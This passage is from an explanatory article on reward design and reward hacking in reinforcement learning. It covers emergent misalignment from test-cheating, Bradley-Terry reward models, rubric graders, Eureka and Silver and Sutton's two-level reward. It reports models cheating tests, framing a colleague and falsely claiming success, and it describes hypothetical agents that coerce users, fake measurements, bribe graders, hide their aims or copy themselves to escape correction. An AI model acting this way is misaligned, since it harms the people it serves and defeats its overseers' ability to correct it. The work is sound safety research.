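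Three measures reduced the effect: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training based on human feedback, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The last, called inoculation prompting, leaves the cheating in place but stops most of the wider misbehaviour. This suggests that the wider misbehaviour depends on what the model associates with cheating as well as on the cheating itself. Jose and Stastny suggest that a model learns from its pretraining text to associate cheating with bad behaviour in general. Rewarding the model for cheating may then strengthen other bad behaviour too, unless the prompt presents cheating as legitimate.

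Other researchers have had mixed results when testing this in open-weight models.

| Study | Models | How the models learned about the cheats | Wider misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic's | Prompts or invented documents | Strong and consistent |
| Golechha and colleagues | Two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Prompts, invented documents or both | Present in some models and tests |
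| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Prompts, with or without invented documents | Clear increase |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B | By finding them during RL | Almost none |

The results from Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute depended heavily on the test. In one test, an AI trading assistant learns that its firm will expand the AI program if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. One of the most affected Olmo models, which had learned about the cheats only from invented documents, framed a colleague in 65% of attempts, but its average over all the tests was 12.8%. A control model of the same size, trained where cheating was impossible, also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour, so cheating may not explain all of the first model's misbehaviour.

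The three studies that found an effect all told the models about the cheats in advance. Yudelson and Ivanov did not tell theirs, and they suggest that invented documents may teach a model to treat cheating as a single trait, possibly one that belongs to a malicious character. Jose and Stastny found the effect without such documents, but their prompts still described the cheats. The models and environments also differed, so comparing the studies can't isolate the cause. Yudelson and Ivanov's two models could become broadly misaligned, since both did so after supervised training on narrow examples of bad behaviour.

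These results give developers another reason to repair faulty environments. Jose and Stastny used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so a model could pass only by cheating. Models trained after the researchers closed the loopholes misbehaved less than those that learned to cheat. Inoculation prompting reduced misbehavior about as much, though Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also warns that common remedies can hide misbehavior until something in the context triggers it, so good results on standard tests are only partly reassuring.

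Inoculation prompting also requires control over the prompts used in training. Jose and Stastny therefore tried to protect a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a helpful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of cheating and defended that view when challenged. But after RL, its average misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents. Asking the model for its opinion of cheating would therefore have wrongly suggested that the training would work.

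The experiment is an extreme case because every problem had faulty tests. When most tasks are sound, honest work also earns reward. These results don't show how many faulty tasks it would take to change a model's behaviour elsewhere.

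## Rewards drawn from measurements, human judgement and models

Nobody can write a formula for whether a shirt is well folded or medical advice is sound. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) uses the story of King Midas to illustrate the danger of trying. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and he lost his food and his daughter. Designers therefore often have a program work out the reward from sources such as people's choices, written criteria, observed behaviour or measurements of the world.

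### Choices between two answers

People find it hard to score answers consistently, but they can usually say which of two is better. A reward model learns from thousands of such choices to give any answer a score. Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a person prefers A is

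$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A score difference of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or a 73% chance of preferring A. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The trained model can score answers that nobody has compared, and RL uses those scores as the reward.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in code. The training used about 900 comparisons of short video clips, which took a person less than an hour. Comparing long answers takes longer. At two minutes each, 10,000 comparisons take about 333 hours, and medical or legal answers need expensive raters.

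The formula calculates how much better one answer is from how consistently people choose it, but consistency doesn't measure the size of the difference in quality. Suppose 99% of raters prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one. The score difference is then about 4.6. If only 73% prefer a safe answer to one that recommends a dangerous dose, because the rest miss the error, the difference is about 1. The reward model therefore penalises the spelling mistake much more heavily. The formula also gives a difference of 0 both when users are evenly split and feel strongly and when none of them cares. Strong optimisation makes such errors matter more, as experiments by Gao and colleagues showed.

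### Grading against a rubric

A rubric makes the criteria explicit. A second language model reads the answer, decides which criteria it meets and adds up the points. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 10 points for advising an emergency call, 5 for asking how long the pain has lasted and −8 for suggesting that the person wait. An answer that only advises the call earns 10 of 15 points, a reward of 0.67. If the answer also says that waiting until morning is fine, it loses 8 points and the reward falls to 0.13.

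Good rubrics take expert time to write, but a program can reuse them for any number of attempts. For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, 262 doctors helped write more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 health conversations. Later that year, Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI trained a language model with rubrics as its reward. Their model scored up to about 30% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model trained with a judge that gave each answer one overall mark. This is good evidence that itemised criteria help, although HealthBench grades with rubrics and so favours a model trained on them.

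A grader can still reward the wrong thing. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models acting as judges often accepted answers that were only a colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". They found the flaw when a model in training stopped solving problems and produced only these short openings. Training a judge on examples of the trick made it much harder to fool this way, but developers can only collect examples of tricks they already know about.

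Other flaws are less obvious. Moonshot AI's 2025 report on its Kimi K2 model describes rubrics that forbid the model to open with a compliment or explain why its own answer is good. The company added these rules to prevent reward hacking, but warned that its grading might still favour confident responses to questions with no clear answer.

### Reward code written by a language model

A language model can write a robot's reward as a program. In 2023, Ma and colleagues presented Eureka, which gives GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a short description of a task. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate rewards, and the system trains a policy on each. It then gives GPT-4 the best policy's results and a record of how each term of its reward changed during training, and GPT-4 writes 16 new versions. Five rounds take 80 training runs, which is practical only because the simulator is fast.

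Eureka's rewards did better than rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. With a curriculum, the method also taught a simulated hand to spin a pen. Its rewards are code that a person can read, which is an advantage over a reward model made of millions of numbers.

Eureka needs a measure of success to pick the best policy in each round, and people had already written one for every task. In the terms of Singh and colleagues' optimal reward framework, Eureka searches for a reward $r$ that helps the agent learn, but someone still has to supply the designer's measure $F$. The researchers also let people give feedback in words after watching a policy, which brings back human judgement and its drawbacks.

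A successor, DrEureka (2024), also has the language model choose the ranges for domain randomisation. A robot dog trained this way walked on a yoga ball in the real world. The prompt includes safety instructions because a robot rewarded only for speed in simulation may learn movements that would strain real motors. In both systems, the reward code can use only quantities that the simulator exposes, so it can reward the exact angle of a pen but not a family's satisfaction with dinner.

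### Goals inferred from behaviour

Inverse RL takes records of someone's behaviour and a model of the alternatives they had, and infers a reward that would explain their choices. The records may take almost no extra effort to collect if people are doing the task anyway. But many rewards fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of 0 for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good.

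Researchers narrow the possibilities by assuming how people choose. A common assumption is that people usually pick better options but make mistakes:

$$P(a) \propto e^{\beta Q(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the total reward the person can expect after choosing $a$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose well. With two options and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

Suppose a kitchen robot observes that its owner leaves the dishes dirty overnight 73% of the time. If $\beta$ is 1, leaving them must be better for the owner than washing them by 1 unit. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the owner chooses almost at random, so leaving them must be better by 10 units. If $\beta$ is −1, the owner would rather have clean dishes but usually does the opposite, perhaps from exhaustion. All three explanations fit the observations equally well, but if the third is correct, the robot should wash the dishes.

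Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2017 that behaviour alone can't separate a person's goals from their mistakes, and that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem. Designers have to add some assumption about how people make mistakes. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* examines how close a learned reward has to be to the intended one before maximising it produces good behaviour. Skalse and colleagues' result on hackable proxies means we can't assume that a fairly close match is enough.

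An assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues proposed in 2016, builds this uncertainty into the agent. The person and the agent receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The agent therefore has a reason to watch the person, ask questions and accept correction.

Suppose a robot is about to throw out an old box. It estimates a 70% chance that throwing the box out is worth +10 to the owner and a 30% chance that it is worth −10, because the box may contain photographs. Throwing it out immediately is worth 7 − 3 = 4 on average, and leaving it is worth 0. If the owner always answers correctly, asking first is worth 7 on average, since the robot throws the box out only when it should. If the owner answers wrongly with probability $e$, asking is worth $7 - 10e$, so the robot should ask only if $e$ is below 0.3. Once the robot is 99% sure that the owner would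 benefit from throwing the box out, it should ask only if the owner is wrong less than 1% of the time.

The robot therefore stops accepting correction as it becomes confident, which is dangerous if its initial assumptions ruled out what the owner wants. The calculation also takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to consider every goal the person might have. In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues made progress on this problem with an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft. It handled more than $10^{400}$ possible goals and reduced the number of actions people needed, though misjudging a goal in Minecraft leads only to a few misplaced blocks.

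### Silver and Sutton's two-level reward

Silver and Sutton object to rewards based on "prejudgement", in which an expert rates an action before anyone knows its consequences. An agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that its raters undervalue. They want rewards grounded in what happens afterwards, such as a student's exam results for a language tutor, or measured tensile strength for an agent looking for stronger materials. People can also supply grounded rewards, for example by reporting whether a cake was good after eating it, instead of predicting this from the recipe.

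One measurement might be enough to produce a capable agent, on the reward-is-enough hypothesis, but users want an agent they can direct towards many different goals. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a reward with two levels:

1. **Lower level.** A user asks the agent to improve their fitness. A neural network receives the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and combines heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken into a single number. The agent learns to increase this number.
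2. **Upper level.** From time to time, the user reports how satisfied they are. Training adjusts the network so that pursuing its number leads to more satisfaction.

In the simplest version, the network is a set of weights, one for each measurement. Suppose it starts with 0.2 for heart rate, 0.2 for sleep and 0.6 for steps. The user tries the plan that earns the most reward, sleeps badly and complains. Training then changes the weights to 0.3 for heart rate, 0.5 for sleep and 0.2 for steps. The scores below show how much each measurement improves.

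| Plan | Heart rate | Sleep | Steps | Reward at first | Reward after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long runs late in the evening | 0.3 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Shorter walks and earlier nights | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

The agent now recommends the shorter walks, though nobody told it to. Silver and Sutton note that one could regard the user's feedback as the agent's real overall reward and the network's output as an internal reward that helps the agent obtain it.

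The scheme has a clear advantage over expert ratings in this example, because a trainer who approved the evening runs in advance could not have known how this person would sleep. Silver and Sutton also expect a little human feedback to direct a lot of independent learning, since the sensors take measurements all day.

But a little feedback may not be enough to choose the weights. Someone who rates the agent weekly gives it 52 ratings a year, which can't determine the weights of 100 measurements. A developer could pool ratings from many users, but the users would want different things. Some measurements also respond very slowly to the agent's actions. An agent rewarded for lower carbon dioxide levels might wait years for a result, and would then have to separate its own effect from everybody else's.

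Silver and Sutton claim three safety benefits for agents that learn from experience. Such an agent could notice when its behaviour was causing distress and behave differently. Its reward could also be corrected by trial and error, so that an agent told to make paperclips would receive a different reward long before it used up the Earth's resources. Finally, experiments in the physical world, such as drug trials, take time, which may limit how fast AI improves itself.

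They admit that people would also have fewer opportunities to intervene, that these agents might be harder to interpret, and that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". The time limit also offers little protection if agents learn mainly in fast simulations, as Silver's company plans.

### Forcing or faking the measurements

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, agrees with Silver and Sutton that future AI will probably rely much more on RL. But Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that their reward would produce an agent indifferent to whether people live or die. He lists ways in which a sufficiently capable agent could increase its reward:

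- It could force the user to exercise continually and prevent them from switching it off.
- It could attach the step counter to a paint shaker.
- It could drug the user to lengthen their sleep.
- It could bribe or threaten whoever marks the Spanish exam.

User feedback at the upper level doesn't remove the problem, because the agent could also force or manipulate the user into giving good feedback. In a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, Silver suggests that a system aiming at human well-being would change its behavior as soon as its paperclips began to cause distress. He adds that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that the idea needs an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replies that distress signals are another measurement the agent could force or fake.

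He interprets the upper level as a small learning system that chooses weights for perhaps a hundred measurements. He calls the set of possible combinations a "100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that a sophisticated method of choosing among them doesn't help if they all reward dangerous behaviour.

Whether a combination is dangerous depends on what the agent can do. A fitness assistant that can only send messages can't lock anyone in a gym, so the two-level reward may work well for it. It could still cheat on a smaller scale, for example by recommending a watch that counts too many steps or asking for a rating just after good news. Silver and Sutton want agents that act independently in the world for months or years, so more of Byrnes's list becomes possible as their research succeeds.

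Advance judgement also has a safety advantage that their argument leaves out. Another group at DeepMind developed a method called MONA, which rewards each step for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of where it is likely to lead, but never for what happens later. An agent therefore gets no reward for a step whose only benefit comes later, through a plan the overseer doesn't understand. Silver and Sutton want agents to find such plans, because some of them will be discoveries. A move that every expert considers a mistake may be a brilliant idea or the first step of a fraud, and an overseer who judges it in advance will discourage both. Byrnes considers MONA too limiting and thinks general intelligence probably requires long-term goals, but he regards this as bad news.

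### When correction comes too late

An agent that plans ahead can't receive a plan's reward before carrying it out, so it uses its learned value function to estimate how good the plan would be. This estimate may be wrong in a new situation. Byrnes uses addictive drugs as an example. The brain's reward system would respond strongly to them, but many people avoid them because they don't want to become addicted. Some people who are already addicted take medicine that blocks the pleasure, changing their own reward to fit their values. This is admirable, but it would be alarming if an agent did the same when its designers expected the reward to control it.

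An agent that never stops learning usually corrects such mistakes. It tries the plan, gets less reward than it expected and lowers its estimate. In the comments on his essay, Byrnes limits his concern to two exceptions. The agent might do something that can't be undone, such as copying itself to another computer or editing its reward. It might also avoid a situation and so never find out that its estimate was wrong.

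Developers already correct flawed rewards by trial and error. They train an agent, and if it behaves badly, they switch it off, change the reward or environment and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for a while and to produce impressive, profitable agents. He thinks it will fail once agents plan well enough to anticipate being corrected, because they could then hide their aims or secure copies of themselves. If so, success with today's agents is weak evidence that the same process will work on much more capable ones.

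A commenter suggests that someone sympathetic to Silver might reply that developers will have time to solve the problem by ordinary iteration before any AI can do irreversible damage. Byrnes answers that nobody knows whether the problem can be solved until somebody solves it. He also expects developers to train away early warning signs and believe they have fixed the problem. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how agents will fail. If agents attempt small, clumsy deceptions long before they can manage large ones, developers can learn from those attempts, provided they treat them as evidence and don't just suppress them.

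Another commenter argues that human feedback would prevent an agent from learning to coerce people. Early in training the agent would be too weak to succeed, so every attempt would earn a bad rating, and it would learn that coercion is bad. Byrnes compares this to predicting that a chess program will never sacrifice its queen because it learned early on that losing the queen is bad. Strong learners find exceptions to their early lessons. The analogy is persuasive for an agent that keeps exploring, as AlphaZero could, because a failed queen sacrifice didn't stop it from trying again in millions of other games. But an agent that expected to be shut down after one failed attempt at coercion would have to be confident of success before it tried.

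### Training honesty as developers train correctness

Byrnes is more optimistic about current language models. He writes in the comments that if a model can learn from feedback that a correct mathematical answer is good, it can learn in the same way that flagrant lying and cheating are bad. In April 2025 he expected AI companies to correct the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model very soon, without any new ideas.

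One of the two kinds of feedback is easier to get than the other. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, but a rater can penalise a lie only after noticing it. If a false claim of success earns 1 when the rater believes it and −1 when the rater detects it, and admitting failure earns 0, then lying earns more on average whenever raters detect fewer than half of the lies. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests suggests that the problem has lasted longer than Byrnes expected, but it doesn't refute his claim about what feedback can teach.

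Some people hope that reward hacking will hold back AI's abilities too. An agent rewarded for research papers that look good may never learn to do research that works, so companies would have to fix their rewards before they could build very capable agents. Byrnes thinks a company could avoid this problem by giving a person a reward button and telling them to press it only when sure they won't regret it. If the task is to earn a billion dollars, for example, the person could wait until the money is in the bank and they have checked where it came from. He compares this to giving someone a few doses of an addictive drug and then controlling the supply.

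The button works only with an agent that can learn from very infrequent rewards, an ability Byrnes expects any general intelligence to have. It would work until the agent could take control of the button. Even before then, he doesn't think it would produce trustworthy alignment research, because people often can't tell a sound argument in that field from a convincing mistake. This is a serious problem for developers who hope AI systems will solve alignment. The commenter who raised the objection was less worried, arguing that checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one.

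### Rewards that would make an agent care

People also learn partly from reward, but most of them don't treat others as obstacles. Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives. Someone without these drives who sees Ahmed join a queue and come away with an ice cream learns only that queueing leads to ice cream. Most people would also feel some pull to do as Ahmed did, especially if they like him. In Byrnes's view, experience can teach an agent any number of facts about what people want without giving it a reason to care.

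Pretraining turns human behaviour directly into the behaviour of today's language models, so a model that has learned to continue text written by mostly decent people will tend to act like them. Byrnes therefore treats these models' apparent kindness as some evidence, with caveats, that they are really kind, but he thinks more RL will weaken that evidence. An agent trained only by RL would not acquire human behaviour in this way. If it behaved well, he would assume it did so because good behaviour was rewarded.

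Nobody knows how the brain's reward system makes kindness feel good. Byrnes suspects that it depends partly on what a person is thinking. Many people, for example, would get little pleasure from admiration won by fraud, even if nobody else could tell. Rewards in RL normally depend on things an outside observer could record, such as whether someone pressed a button. To build a reward that depends on thoughts, designers would have to read an agent's thoughts reliably. Training on those readings might also teach the agent to think in ways they fail to detect, as a commenter points out. Byrnes acknowledges the risk and compares it to compassion fatigue, in which people shut out suffering that is too painful to think about. He thinks it is too early to call the problem unsolvable.

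Byrnes's later post *Reward Function Design*, from December 2025, argues that these instincts seem to prove that some reward functions produce agents that are not ruthless. The companion post, *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, says that there is still no good solution and that researchers have considered too narrow a range of rewards. It also says that his hypotheses about the brain need much more work, including detailed maps of the connections between neurons. Byrnes was no less worried in July 2026, when he published a list of questions and answers titled *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI*.

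Another commenter doubts that any reward could make an AI care about people. The commenter argues that people care about the world beyond their own feelings because evolution and culture shaped them from outside, so an AI's concern for people would also have to come from its design or from imitation. Byrnes replies that evolution often works through reward. For example, it gave people an innate fear of heights, which ordinary learning turns into sensible behaviour near cliffs. They agree that experience alone won't make an agent care about people, but disagree about whether the right reward could.

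Human instincts are also an imperfect model to copy. Byrnes himself notes that Europeans, who had the same social drives as anyone else, killed and enslaved Native Americans and took their land. Humans are evidence that a mind can be both highly intelligent and kind, but not that it will stay kind to people it could dispossess.

### What Silver and Sutton have said since

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X the day after the essay appeared. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asks whether AI systems are threatening us when they don't exist yet, and suggests that people are projecting their fear onto an unfamiliar "other". Byrnes points out that Silver and Sutton reason in detail about agents that don't exist yet in their own paper. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports a speech Sutton gave that September. According to the headline, he thinks the fear of AI is exaggerated.

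In a 2023 discussion that Rifat summarises in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton also argued that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to grant autonomy to advanced AI one day. This view gives him less reason to look for a reward that keeps an agent permanently tied to what people want. So part of his disagreement with Byrnes is about values, and better evidence on reward hacking would not settle that part.

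Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, was valued at $5 billion by September 2026, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (2026). It hopes to reach superintelligence with the methods that DeepMind used to master games.

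The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* describes how Silver expects his agent to learn, but not what it would be rewarded for. This question hardly arose for AlphaZero, which only had to win games, but it will for an agent that learns about everything else. As Huang and Lin describe it, Silver's agent would start without pretraining, so it would not inherit the human habits that Byrnes finds partly reassuring in language models.
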